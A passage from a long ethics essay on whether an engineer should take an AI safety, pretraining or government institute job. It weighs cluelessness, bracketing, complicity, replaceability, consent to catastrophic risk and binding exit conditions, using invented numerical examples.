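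Both forms can rank options in a circle. Suppose job A gives one group 2 points, job B gives it 1 and job C gives it 0. A second group's points again depend on an unknown fact. If it is true, that group gets 2 points from A, 20 from B and 10 from C. If it is false, the group gets 10 from A, 2 from B and 20 from C. A beats B and B beats C on the first group alone, because the better job for the second group in each pair depends on the unknown fact. But C beats A, because it gives the second group at least 8 more points and the first group only 2 fewer. Someone who compared jobs in pairs could keep switching jobs, lose a little each time and return to the job she started with.

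Kollin and colleagues answer that she should choose a whole plan in advance. She first discards any plan that at some step is determinately worse than another workable plan, then uses bracketing to choose among the rest. They admit that this method may not lead her to gather information, even when the information could show her how to judge effects she now sets aside. That is a serious gap in a method for choosing a career, since people often take a first job partly to learn whether the work helps.

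### Malaria, AI and the same people

Bracketing seems to favour near-term work, as Kollin and colleagues conclude, because effects on people alive today are usually easier to judge. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill doubt that any reasonable set includes a function on which work on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues think this is too confident, because efforts to prevent catastrophes can backfire. For example, cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone build a biological weapon.

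But AI safety also matters for people alive now, since a catastrophe could kill even the children whom the nets protect. One unit in the engineer's estimates is a one-in-a-billion change in the chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, one unit changes the expected number of deaths among them by eight. The institute job's expected effect therefore lies anywhere between 4 more deaths and 16 fewer. Suppose she could instead keep the ordinary job and donate enough for nets to save five children. The nets are determinately better for those five, but the comparison is unclear for everyone else because the institute job might raise or lower the risk. Both forms of bracketing therefore choose the nets.

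Suppose she learns enough about the institute to rule out harm, and its range narrows to between +0.8 and +2. The institute then saves between 6.4 and 16 people now alive, depending on the function, and both forms of bracketing choose it, even if she has no opinion about the far future. If the real stakes are thousands of times larger than in this invented example, as earlier estimates suggested, AI work would win by far more once she could rule out harm. So bracketing favours malaria work over AI safety only while she can't tell whether the safety job raises or lowers the risk to people alive today.

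Bracketing can permit useful risky work, then, but it does badly on the second test. Suppose the pretraining job would improve a product enough to save ten million users an hour each. Even if the job raised the chance of catastrophe by 50 units, a user with 40 years left to live would lose only about a minute of expected life, so each user is determinately better off. For everybody else the comparison is unclear, because her set includes a function on which acceleration slightly reduces the risk. Under both forms of bracketing, those people are left out and pretraining is preferred to the ordinary job, although it might kill about 400 people on average. If the added risk were larger, the benefit would have to be larger too, but a new medicine could provide it. To forbid the gamble, she would have to show that acceleration does harm on every function in her set.

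### Who or what counts as a beneficiary

DiGiovanni has raised the objection that bracketing's recommendation depends on how effects are grouped. One can say that donating malaria nets saves children and that its other effects are unclear. One could just as well argue that the donation makes a possible future with an enormous number of happy lives less likely, and say that its other effects are unclear. The first grouping favours donating and the second doesn't, so the recommendation is arbitrary without a reason to prefer one of them.

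Our choices affect who will be born, which complicates the seemingly natural approach of grouping effects by person. Vast numbers of happy people will exist only if the engineer joins the company, which might count in favour of joining, but vast numbers of others will exist only if she doesn't, which might count against it. Kollin and colleagues suggest grouping by regions of space and time instead. A region in the far future might contain a happy person whichever job she takes, so she can't say which job is better for that region and sets it aside. This gives clearer guidance, but Clifton concedes that regions of space and time don't seem to matter morally.

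*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially, defends both grouping by person and the bottom-up form that Kollin and colleagues rejected. The essay shared second prize in the competition for critiques. In the example above, Ana has a clear reason to object to project B, while neither Ben nor Cleo has a clear reason to object to either project. If concern for others means concern for particular people, Ana's is the only complaint, and B's higher total doesn't address it. The essay supports this with an example of an infinite line of people, one at each whole number of welfare points. If everyone gains 100 points, there is still exactly one person at each number. A ranking based only on the overall pattern would show no improvement, although everyone is better off.

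Mogensen wasn't fully convinced. Suppose "Twiggy" names whoever would get the 20 points from project B, whether Ben or Cleo. Twiggy is certain to be worse off under A, so Twiggy has a complaint too. The verdict now depends on whether Twiggy counts as a person, which is the grouping problem again.

Clifton found the essay compelling but questioned how it handles people who don't exist yet. Suppose Alice will live, and live happily, only if we choose one option. If her welfare counts as zero otherwise, it counts in favour of that option. The same is true of countless others like her, so the total becomes unclear again. Impartial Partially replied that people who never exist have no welfare level at all, not even zero, but that we still have a reason not to create someone who would suffer terribly. If the choice that creates her would also save someone from malaria, it may really be unclear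 what to do, and a good theory should reflect that.

That reply defends the theory but makes it less useful to the engineer. DiGiovanni said the essay had moved him towards the bottom-up form, though he thinks moments in a person's life may be a better unit than whole persons. But he expects people won't be able to use the best-justified forms of bracketing to decide what to do, because even a malaria donation is good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

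### When moral theories disagree

DiGiovanni has extended bracketing to people who give some weight to several moral theories. The engineer may think that total consequences matter, but also that it is wrong to expose people to deadly risks without their consent. If she is clueless about total consequences, the first theory doesn't rank pretraining against the ordinary job. Averaging the two theories could then leave her with no answer, because the range from very bad to very good consequences is too wide for a definite objection to settle the comparison. DiGiovanni proposes setting aside the theory that makes the comparison unclear and deciding on the rest. The objection to imposing risks then rules out pretraining, which ordinary bracketing couldn't do in the example above.

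He argues that this isn't arbitrary, because a theory that ranks neither option above the other gives no reason against choosing either and so shouldn't affect the decision. *Impartial Partially* accepts the argument but points out that DiGiovanni's rule doesn't fully follow it. The rule works from the top down, selecting the largest groups of theories that together produce a verdict, so a theory with no verdict of its own can stay in a group and affect the result.

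The rule also has a milder form of the grouping problem, since its answer may depend on whether someone who values both honesty and loyalty treats them as parts of one theory or as two theories. It can permit the institute job if the job is acceptable under her other theories, and it can forbid a gamble that is wrong under them. But people who give weight to different theories will reach different answers, and the rule doesn't help someone who cares only about total consequences.

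### Spreading bets across people

A funder or a whole field can support several options at once. Worldview diversification, a practice associated with Open Philanthropy, means dividing resources among the options favored by different sets of assumptions about what matters and what works. Ordinary expected value supports some spreading because the tenth person on a project usually adds less than the first, and using a set of probabilities instead of a single estimate gives another reason to spread.

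Suppose a friend of the engineer could campaign for laws that slow AI down. The campaign would delay AI by half a day but also get in the way of some useful research, at a cost of 1 unit. It scores 0.5*c* − 1, which runs from −1.5 to +4. The company safety job, with its other numbers at their central values, scores 3 − 0.5*c*, from −2 to +3.5. Neither is determinately better than an ordinary job. But if one of them takes the safety job and the other campaigns, their total is

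$$(3-0.5c)+(0.5c-1)=+2$$

whatever *c* is. Together they do good on every function in the set.

Two bets offset each other when the same unknown affects them in opposite directions. Two safety jobs at rival companies don't offset each other, because both do badly if acceleration is very harmful, and their total runs from −4 to +7. Two bets with unrelated unknowns don't either, since both could be at their worst together. The campaign offsets the safety job only if a day of delay gained through the law is worth as much as a day lost through the engineer's work. If the law just moved development to more careless companies, the two values of *c* would differ and wouldn't cancel.

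Other people's bets don't change the difference one person makes with her career. If ten engineers already have safety jobs, one more campaigner changes the total by 0.5*c* − 1, the same as if there were none. Under maximality, the field's imbalance therefore gives her no new reason to campaign. The pair becomes an option only if she and her friend decide together, or if she can make both bets herself, for instance by taking the company job and donating enough of her salary to fund the campaign. The imbalance can give her a reason to campaign if she judges the whole field by its worst case. If *c* is 10, the ten engineers score −20. An eleventh would lower that to −22, but a campaigner would raise it to −16.

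Tossing a coin between the safety job and the campaign may seem to let one person hold both bets. Before the toss, her expected value is +1 on every function, so tossing is determinately better than an ordinary job. Thornley (2026) uses mixtures like this in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*. Under standard assumptions, if an option isn't best on any function, some random mixture of the others beats it on all of them. The ordinary job is never best here, because the safety job beats it whenever *c* is below 6 and the campaign beats it whenever *c* is above 2.

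Clifton replied that the advantage disappears once the coin lands. If the result is the safety job, she faces the same range of −2 to +3.5 as before and has no more reason to prefer the job to retail. Two friends who split the work don't have this problem, because both bets go ahead.

Looking for an offsetting bet can also show that a gamble is a bad one. Offsetting the pretraining job's score of −5*c* would take ten campaigners, who would also lower the total by 10 units, so the eleven people together would score −10 whatever *c* is. They would do better on every function if they all took ordinary jobs.

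## Complicity, integrity and the rule against doing harm

The decision rules compare the outcomes of accepting each of the engineer's offers. She might also object to doing certain work herself, even if someone else would otherwise do it with worse results.

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate and can't find a job. As the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* tells the story, poor health limits the work George can do. His wife has to work, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job researching chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but points out that the laboratory will carry on regardless. He also knows that the job would otherwise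 go to a more zealous chemist, who would advance the research faster.

Utilitarians judge acts by the total well-being they produce, so they would tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams objects mainly to how utilitarians reach this answer. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) divides the objection into two complaints. One is that utilitarianism makes George as responsible for what the zealous chemist would do as for what he does himself. The other is about integrity, which for Williams means acting on the commitments central to one's life. He thinks it absurd to expect George to drop his opposition to these weapons whenever other people's plans change which act would produce the most well-being.

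A utilitarian can reply that George's distress counts too, but Williams thinks this mistakes a conviction for an unpleasant feeling. A better reply is that the people the weapons would kill have more at stake than George does. If he refuses in order to keep his integrity, and the weapons arrive a year sooner as a result, other people suffer the harm.

George's choice is more like taking a pretraining job than a safety job. He would be doing the work he opposes and would help only by doing less of it than his rival. A frontier AI company hires the candidate it expects to do more, so a pretraining engineer could copy George only by working slowly on purpose. Oskar Schindler did something similar when he ran a munitions factory inefficiently for the Nazis while protecting 1,200 Jewish workers. But Schindler acted in an emergency, while the engineer has other job offers.

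Safety research, by contrast, could be what her commitments require. If she has organised her life around preventing an AI disaster, turning down work that might prevent one could violate her integrity more than taking it. But if she is equally committed to never helping anyone build an AI they can't control, integrity won't settle the choice.

### Three jobs at one company

*On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) distinguishes several ways of being involved in other people's wrongdoing. In Lepora's summary of this account (*On complicity and compromise*, 2017), complicity is a secondary and at least potentially causal contribution to a wrong that somebody else commits. People who commit the wrong together are more than complicit, and each bears full responsibility. Someone who pardons a wrong that is wholly in the past may contribute nothing to it and so be less than complicit.

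An engineer can therefore be complicit only if the company is doing something wrong. No AI company is trying to kill everyone, but it may be wrong to expose everyone to a risk of death without their agreement. Someone who thinks the risk is acceptable has no reason to worry about being complicit in it.

The contribution must also be voluntary. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, add that the contributor must know, or be at fault for not knowing, both that she is contributing and that what she contributes to is wrong. She doesn't have to share the wrongdoer's aims. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives their formula for how much blame she bears:

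$$\text{blame} = (R \times B \times C) + (R \times S)$$

$R$ is her responsibility, which depends on how freely and knowingly she acts. $B$ is how bad the main wrong is, $C$ is the size of her contribution, and $S$ is how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery, but his $R$ is zero, so he isn't to blame.

Here are some invented scores for people at the same AI company, with $R$ = 1 and $B$ = 10:

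| Employee | $C$ | $S$ | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities engineer who wants the company to win the race | 0.5 | 3 | 8 |
| Safety researcher who wants the company to win the race | 0.1 | 3 | 4 |
| Safety researcher who only wants to prevent a disaster | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Security engineer who only wants to stop theft | 0.2 | 0 | 2 |

None of them can easily claim not to know the danger. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that senior employees are more concerned than junior ones. Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, thought its staff understood the danger better than OpenAI's did. On Lepora and Goodin's account, a worried employee is *more* blameworthy than a colleague who does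 the same work unaware of the danger, unless the colleague ought to have known about it.

The size of a contribution depends partly on how essential it is. A contribution is essential if the wrong wouldn't have happened without it in any similar situation. It is potentially essential if it is necessary only when events take a certain course, like a backup assassin's contribution if the first assassin fails. Most capabilities engineers make contributions that are at most potentially essential, because the company has many such engineers, but their work leads directly to more powerful models. A security engineer's work contributes less directly, but the company might not keep its lead for long if anyone could steal its models.

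Closeness to the harm also matters. A safety researcher is usually further from it than the people who train the model. But if the company releases a dangerous model because she approved it, she is closer to the harm than an engineer who finished working on the model months earlier.

The formula ignores the good each person does. A safety researcher who prevents ten times as much harm as she contributes gets the same score as one who contributes as much and prevents none. Lepora and Goodin deal with this separately. An aid worker who supplies a warlord to feed starving people may be choosing the lesser evil, but they think she should admit that it is an evil instead of pointing to her pure intentions.

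Stanbury and colleagues apply the account to fertility doctors whose clinics push expensive treatments that don't work. They argue that complicity always counts against a doctor, but whether she is to blame overall depends on how she responds. She could challenge the practice, reduce her part in it, or openly explain her role while raising concerns. Carlsmith's public warning about the company he was joining is an example of the last response. The safety researcher in the table could do the same, but Stanbury and colleagues say the response has to be more than a token gesture.

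### "Someone else would do it"

In the earlier estimates, replaceability reduced both the good and the harm the engineer would do. MacAskill also uses it to defend taking a harmful job on moral grounds. Most people think it is wrong to kill one patient and use her organs to save five others, because you sacrifice her for them. MacAskill argues that Sophie's petrochemical job is different, since the pollution would happen anyway and the supposed victims may gain from her donations. He doesn't extend the argument to hit men or concentration camp guards.

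People who run AI companies also use the excuse. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. If the heads of several companies reason this way, each helps make that belief true for the others.

In Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman makes him worse off, since he would have died anyway. Parfit concludes that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. Similarly, if two engineers are equally willing to do a harmful pretraining job, the one who takes it can't excuse herself by saying the other would have done it. The comparison is imperfect because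 both gunmen fire and only one engineer does the work, but that difference does little to excuse her.

Another of Parfit's cases is more favorable to the safety researcher. A poisoner has given a man something that will soon kill him painfully. A bystander can save another person's life, but only in a way that also kills the poisoned man, immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks the bystander should do it. On his view, the people who together harm the man are the smallest group who could have spared him by acting differently, and only the poisoner belongs to that group. If the company would develop AI just as fast without her, a safety researcher who makes its models less dangerous is like the bystander. If her work speeds the company up, she contributes to the harm, as the poisoner does.

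Saying that one engineer's share of the harm is tiny doesn't help much. *Being implicated* gives the example of Kim, who has so often failed to save money that she can't afford to repair her car. Saving on any one of those occasions wouldn't have paid for the repair, but she can still learn something about not saving from her predicament. The donations in MacAskill's argument may also be too small to offset the harm done by a whole industry. A blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre quotes a Wall Street veteran who thinks that everyone in mortgage securitisation together would have to give away more than they ever made to undo the harm they caused.

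In their review of AI companies, 80,000 Hours add the common-sense objection that if you believe your work would be harmful overall, there is a strong moral case for not doing it yourself, even if it would get done anyway. They develop this in *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, where they recommend avoiding, by default, jobs that directly cause significant harm, even for the greater good. They urge special caution when people also stand to gain money or status.

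They also give rough thresholds. Their impression is that many philosophers would allow someone to break a moral rule if the benefits were about 100 times the harms, though some would accept 10 times and others would want more than 1,000. If the harm is only a side effect, benefits of two to five times the harm might be enough. In the earlier central estimate, the company safety job did 3 units of good and 2 units of harm, a ratio of only 1.5. The harm from each day of acceleration, $c$, would have to fall from 4 to 3 for the ratio to reach 2, and to 1.2 for it to reach 5.

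That seems to rule out the job, but the thresholds suit cases in which some people lose so that others gain. The Petrie-Flom Center (2013) gives the example of a bombing raid that would kill 100 civilians as a side effect of saving 101 others, which seems wrong even though it saves a life overall. A safety job mostly endangers and protects the *same* people, so a lower ratio could be enough, provided the job lowers their risk overall.

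### Good effects and other people's choices

Carlsmith treats a job's expected effects and its permissibility as separate questions. Taking a job could do more good than harm and still be wrong, just as killing the patient for her organs would be. He thinks at least some people he knows at AI companies, including Hubinger, pass both tests. But he offers this as an intuition, and it partly concerns people he was about to join.

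He adds that the right choice may depend on what similar people decide. On some decision theories, you should consider that people who reason as you do will probably reach the same decision, even if you have no influence on them. Suppose 500 equally good engineers apply for 100 pretraining jobs. If one withdraws, the company hires somebody else. But if 450 of them reason alike, they will probably all apply or all withdraw, and if they withdraw, the 50 remaining applicants can fill only half the jobs. On these theories, an engineer among the 450 should give weight to what happens if they all withdraw, and can no longer assume that someone else would do the job.

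If only 300 people reason alike, the other 200 can fill every job. Carlsmith makes a similar reply when he considers whether Anthropic should shut down on its own. One could see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company has a reason to race but all would be better off if none did, so perhaps Anthropic should follow the policy it wants everyone to follow. Carlsmith answers that competitors determined to race regardless don't base their choices on the kind of reasoning Anthropic would be using.

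His reply is about companies and is less convincing for individual employees. A reckless company can replace Anthropic in the race, but hundreds of experienced researchers are harder to replace at once. The 533 Anthropic employees who signed the July letter may well think alike about other things too. Carlsmith also thinks "someone else would do it" is a bad excuse from anyone who mainly wants to be involved in something exciting.

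Correlated choices can also count against taking a safety job. One more safety researcher at Anthropic might do good, but if everyone who reasons like her joins too, nonprofits and governments will have fewer people who can check the company's work.

### The paralysis argument

So far the objection to harmful work has relied on the common belief that doing harm is worse than failing to help. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, try to show that this belief leads to absurd conclusions. Their argument has five premises:

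1. Almost everything you do has a huge number of unforeseeable effects, and in the long run these matter more than the effects you can foresee.
2. Doing harm is worse than allowing an equal harm to happen.
3. The reason not to harm one person is stronger than the reason to give someone else an equal benefit.
4. Giving someone a benefit isn't much better, if at all, than allowing them to receive it.
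5. You have no more reason to expect unforeseeable harms, or unforeseeable benefits, if you act than if you do nothing.

It follows that you should do as little as possible. The argument for the first premise is that small delays change who is born, as in Greaves's example of the old lady. If you drive to the supermarket for milk, some of the people who exist as a result will one day cause fatal car accidents, and others will prevent them.

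The third premise is meant to explain why you may not drive over one person to reach five who are drowning. The second can't explain this alone, because driving over the one would also actively save the five. The fourth comes from a case where you can use a vial of medicine to save one person or leave it for somebody else, who will use it to save five. You should obviously leave it, so saving people yourself can't matter much more than letting them be saved.

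Suppose the trip will eventually kill 1,000 people and save 1,000 others, and that harm you do counts twice as much as anything else. The trip then scores 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000, and the milk is worth too little to make up for that. If you stay at home, just as many people may die and be saved, but you only allow those deaths, so they don't count double and the score is zero. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the trip to rolling magic dice that are about as likely to kill a stranger as to save one, and that pay you a dollar for rolling. Few people who believe in a rule against doing harm would roll the dice.

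MacAskill and Mogensen want people who believe in such a rule to explain how they avoid the conclusion that everyone should sit still until they starve, which MacAskill and Mogensen don't endorse themselves. The engineer could also use such an explanation to work out whether the rule forbids her from taking the company job.

Lenman holds that we should ordinarily ignore effects that even a conscientious person couldn't foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen object that there is no sensible probability below which we may ignore a risk. Any such cut-off would let you press a button that has slightly less than that probability of killing a million people. Even if Lenman is right, we can't ignore the risks of a pretraining job as we can those of a trip to the supermarket, because the people who build frontier AI have publicly described the danger.

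**Other people do the harm.** The accidents in the example happen through the free choices of drivers who aren't born yet, and a capabilities engineer could similarly say that executives decide which models to release. But this reasoning would also excuse an arms trader who sells to a murderous dictator, and MacAskill and Mogensen think the trader should refuse even if a less scrupulous competitor would make the sale. (This is in tension with MacAskill's earlier defence of replaceability, although that defence relied on donations that benefit the victims.) *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* suggests a narrower idea of causing harm, which might let us blame the arms trader without blaming every supplier whose goods made some murder possible. A pretraining engineer is much closer to the trader than to those suppliers, though a security engineer could be closer to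 the suppliers.

**Nobody is worse off in expectation.** A trip to the supermarket is as likely to help any particular stranger as to hurt them, so perhaps nobody can object to it. This defence would also cover a safety job that lowers everyone's risk, but not a pretraining job that raises it.

**The act aims at a better long-run future.** MacAskill and Mogensen find this the most promising answer. The argument assumes that foreseeable benefits are small compared with unforeseeable effects, which isn't true of an attempt to prevent human extinction. But this answer permits little except such attempts, which makes morality extremely demanding. It seems to favour AI safety work, but it would equally support a company that sincerely believes it is racing for humanity's sake.

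This last answer still requires the expected good to outweigh the harm after the harm is given extra weight. If harm counts double, the earlier job with a small chance of serious harm scores 8 − 6 = +2 instead of 8 − 3 = +5, and still passes. The 51/49 job falls from 51 − 49 = +2 to 51 − 98 = −47, and fails. So anyone who gives extra weight to harm, even if she avoids paralysis, needs much better odds than Karnofsky's "50+ε%". And if she has no defensible probabilities, she can't show that the job passes.

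### Risks that nobody agreed to

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks your permission to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing you and your family. But AI companies, Häggström points out, take risks with eight billion lives and have asked almost nobody. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction from AI as a whole. If companies took that chance with each new model, however, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

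The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) think the danger is much greater than one in a million. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent for five of the 24 risks they considered, even assuming that companies and governments take cost-effective precautions. Many frameworks for managing risk would call a 10 percent chance over five years intolerable.

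The medical rule that each patient must consent wouldn't work here. If every person could veto a project that affected them, no large project would go ahead, including any plan to make AI safer. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks we have nothing like that yet.

A case from MacAskill and Mogensen suggests that the safety researcher can't justify her work just by answering that she is *lowering* the risk. A town considers buying a self-driving ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Everyone in town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance would raise everyone's chance of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen still think it would be wrong for the town to use it.

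But towns already use ordinary ambulances, which speed through red lights and sometimes hit people, and few of us object because we are safer with them. The self-driving one seems worse because it deliberately kills one person to save others. A safety researcher doesn't plan for anyone to die, so her job is more like driving an ordinary ambulance. If her work makes everyone safer, most people would have little reason to complain. But with a range of −9 to +7, the engineer can't honestly promise them that it will.

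This answer is harder for the company to give. Suppose a reckless company racing alone would create a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, which would fall to 15 percent if a careful company joined and close to zero if nobody raced. The careful company can truthfully say it has lowered the risk by five percentage points. But the two companies together, like Parfit's gunmen, still impose a 15 percent risk on people who never accepted it. Those people can reasonably ask the careful company to work for an agreement that would stop both. Its employees can press for one too, and a safety researcher who helps the company resist such an agreement loses much of her defence.

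The government institute has an advantage here, because it works for officials voters can remove. That power isn't the informed consent Häggström wants, but a company's customers and shareholders can't consent for everyone else.

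## Making the choice and deciding in advance when to leave

The engineer now has estimates, moral objections and several decision rules that give different answers. The order in which she uses them matters, because an attractive offer can influence the estimates she uses to judge it.

### Seven steps

1. List at least three real options. An option is real if somebody is hiring for it and she would accept it. Besides government institutes, 80,000 Hours suggest think tanks, university groups, nonprofits such as METR that test models for dangerous abilities, and companies that build AI products without advancing the frontier. People often compare the job they want with doing nothing. The company job beat retail by 1 point but the institute by only 0.2. Someone making this mistake has usually applied to just one place.

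2. Write down the estimates before any offer arrives. She should date them and give a friend a copy. Once a company names a salary, it is tempting to find reasons why the job looks better than it did. Watch for revisions that all point the same way. If she changed five unrelated numbers and had no bias, the chance that all five changes favoured the offer would be 1 in 32.

3. Find the quantity that flips the sign. For the company job this is $c$, the harm from each day of acceleration. The job does harm if $c$ is above 6 and is worse than the institute job if $c$ is above 4.4. People tend to work on whichever number is easiest to look up. If her spreadsheet keeps growing but no plausible new entry could change the answer, she is researching the wrong thing.

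4. Consult informed people who disagree. She needs at least one who would take the job and one who would refuse it, and should ask both what would change their minds. If she could have predicted every answer, she has been collecting support. If nearly everyone she asks thinks the job is harmful, she may be the mistaken optimist of the unilateralist's curse.

5. Apply moral limits. She writes down what she won't do whatever the total comes to, such as pretraining or helping a company fight regulation, and crosses out any job that requires it. The common mistake is to treat a limit as one more cost that a big enough benefit can outweigh. Someone doing this will find that the limit moves every time a good offer crosses it. If she thinks large benefits do justify exceptions, she should write down how large.

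6. Choose a decision rule before adding up the scores. In the earlier comparison, the highest central estimate favoured the company and equal weight on the best and worst cases favoured the institute, so anyone who tries both rules can have whichever answer she likes. A person who has picked her rule this way usually can't name an attractive job that it would make her turn down.

7. Set a review date and exit conditions before the first day of work. Most people can say that they would leave if things went badly. Fewer can say what they would have to see, or by when.

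### What a trial is worth

The last step can change the value of the job more than any other. Suppose the company job has only two possible outcomes, the best of the earlier range (+7, with probability 0.625) and the worst (−9, with probability 0.375). Committing to the full stay then has an expected value of 4.375 − 3.375 = +1. Now suppose she can tell which outcome she is heading for after six months, an eighth of the four-year stay. She could then move to the institute, which is worth 0.8 for a full stay.

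In the good case she stays, and the job is worth 7. In the bad case she does one eighth of the harm and spends the remaining seven eighths of the time at the institute:

$$\tfrac{1}{8}(-9)+\tfrac{7}{8}(0.8) = -1.125+0.7 = -0.425$$

The whole plan is worth 0.625 × 7 − 0.375 × 0.425, or about 4.2, which is four times the value of committing to the same job.

But this assumes that she really leaves. If $q$ is the chance that she leaves in the bad case, the plan is worth about

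$$1+3.2q$$

If she leaves half the time, that comes to 2.6. If she never leaves, it is 1.0, and she gains nothing from the trial. Raising $q$ from a half to one adds 1.6 units, twice the value of the institute job.

Having a good job to go to matters much less. If the institute has filled its post by then and she goes into retail, the plan is still worth about 4.0, because most of the gain comes from stopping the harm.

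With worse odds, whether she should join at all can depend on $q$. If the good and bad outcomes were equally likely, committing would be worth −1, and the plan would be worth about −1 + 4.3$q$. The plan would then beat the institute job only if she had at least a 42 percent chance of leaving when she should.

The trial also has to show whether her work does net good or harm. If what she sees in those six months is right only 60 percent of the time, and she always acts on it, the plan's value falls from 4.2 to about 1.6. If it is no better than chance, the plan is worth 0.9, slightly less than committing, because she will sometimes leave a good job for no reason.

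### What she can and can't find out on the job

The engineer's best and worst cases are 16 points apart. Five of those points come from $s$, the direct good her work does, and 11 come from $c$, the net harm of speeding up AI by a day. By doing the job, she will learn a lot about $s$ and something about $d$, the number of days by which she speeds up AI. She will learn almost nothing about $c$, because a day's speed-up looks the same from inside the company whether it does 10 units of harm or a little good.

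She can see whether her team gets the computing power that managers promised, which is how OpenAI's superalignment researchers learned that the company had broken a public pledge. She can also count the hours she spends on capabilities work and see whether anyone ever delays or changes a release because of her tests. But she can't see whether those tests attracted investors, gave regulators a false sense of security, or changed the long-run risk.

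She can see enough to catch some bad cases. With $d$ and $c$ at their central values, the job does harm if $s$ is below 2, and it is worse than the institute job if $s$ is below 2.8. If a year of her work hasn't affected any decisions, $s$ may well be that low.

She can conclude much less from a good year. A promotion or a well-received paper is evidence that she is good at the work, but $c$ could still be 10. So at each review she has to estimate $c$ again from evidence outside her job, such as how quickly companies catch up after delays. An employee can't make this estimate much better than an outsider can, and may want a particular answer more strongly.

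### What distorts her judgment

Frontier companies pay partly in equity (shares or rights to shares), which employees usually earn in stages. 80,000 Hours note that the pay often rewards people for staying longer, at least in the first few years, and that some employees don't leave as soon as they think they should. This effect, known as "golden handcuffs", lowers $q$ in the calculation above.

Insiders disagree about how much equity affects their judgment. Carlsmith's readers asked why he was willing to accept shares in Anthropic. Another employee replied that they had argued internally for measures that would cost the company money, and had never noticed themselves thinking about their equity. A reader pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed and admitted to having many biases, but thought that friends, status and a secure job influenced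 them far more than shares did. Carlsmith decided to accept the shares for the time being, partly because of what he could donate, and to reconsider once he knew the job better.

One argument for holding shares is that colleagues may listen more to a person who calls for caution if she will lose money along with them. A binding pledge to donate the shares to charity removes most of the private gain, though she might still want the company to do well so that the charities receive more.

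The influence of colleagues' views may be harder to guard against than the influence of money. One of the anonymous experts in 80,000 Hours' survey guesses that much of the optimism about alignment at these companies comes from motivated reasoning and social conformity. The same expert describes how inertia can keep someone in a comfortable job, getting promoted but never quite getting around to the most important safety work. Another would recommend taking a capabilities job to learn skills only to people who keep friends who worry about AI and keep reading new work about the risk.

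These are personal impressions, not measurements, and so is Zarkesh's account of how wanting Anthropic to stay ahead made compromises on safety easier to justify. Some testimony also suggests the opposite. Marks of Anthropic says senior staff are *more* worried than junior staff, which we wouldn't expect if time at a company simply reduced people's fears.

A workforce can also become more optimistic without anyone changing their mind, if optimists are more likely to join and pessimists are more likely to leave. Suppose the 100 engineers best placed to judge a company are evenly split on whether it does good. Forty of the optimists and ten of the pessimists join, so four in five employees think the company does good. If half of those pessimists then leave, the share rises to eight in nine. A newcomer who hears the same opinion from eight out of nine colleagues may take it as strong evidence,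 even though the original 100 engineers were evenly split.

Leaving is even harder when the job has become part of a person's identity. Someone who has moved cities for a job and told her family that it might help prevent a catastrophe has to give up part of how she sees herself as well as her salary when she decides that it doesn't.

She shouldn't resolve never to change her mind, since her colleagues may be right. Carlsmith refused to make that commitment for the same reason. But she can test a new belief by writing down the argument that convinced her and asking whether she would have accepted it before she joined. If she can't find one, and only notices that she worries less than she used to, she has probably absorbed the views of the people around her. Her dated estimates from the second step record how worried she was, which she may otherwise forget. 80,000 Hours also suggest that a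 researcher spend some working time with an outside safety group and keep friends whose incomes don't depend on the company's success.

### Exit conditions that bind

A usable exit condition names something she can observe, a date or period, and what she will do. The thresholds below are only illustrations.

| Too vague to bind | Usable |
|---|---|
| Leave if the company stops caring about safety | Leave if it releases a model that failed a test in its own published policy and gives no public explanation within 30 days |
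| Leave if my job drifts | Ask for a transfer if capabilities work takes over a quarter of my hours for two months running, and leave if nothing has changed three months later |
| Leave if my team loses support | Leave if the team has had less than half its promised computing power for six months |
| Leave if I can't speak freely | Leave if managers block two safety findings in a year without a security reason |
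| Leave if the work isn't helping | Leave after 12 months if I can't name one decision that my team's work changed |

Vague conditions for leaving fail because the job may have distorted the judgment of the person applying them. Carlsmith's public statement contains both a condition he can check and a vague one. He would treat being unable to do roughly the public writing he wants to do as a strong reason to leave, and he can check whether that has happened. He also hopes to admit it and leave if he concludes that joining was a mistake, which is honest but depends entirely on what he comes to think. Publishing both conditions at least lets other people ask him about them.

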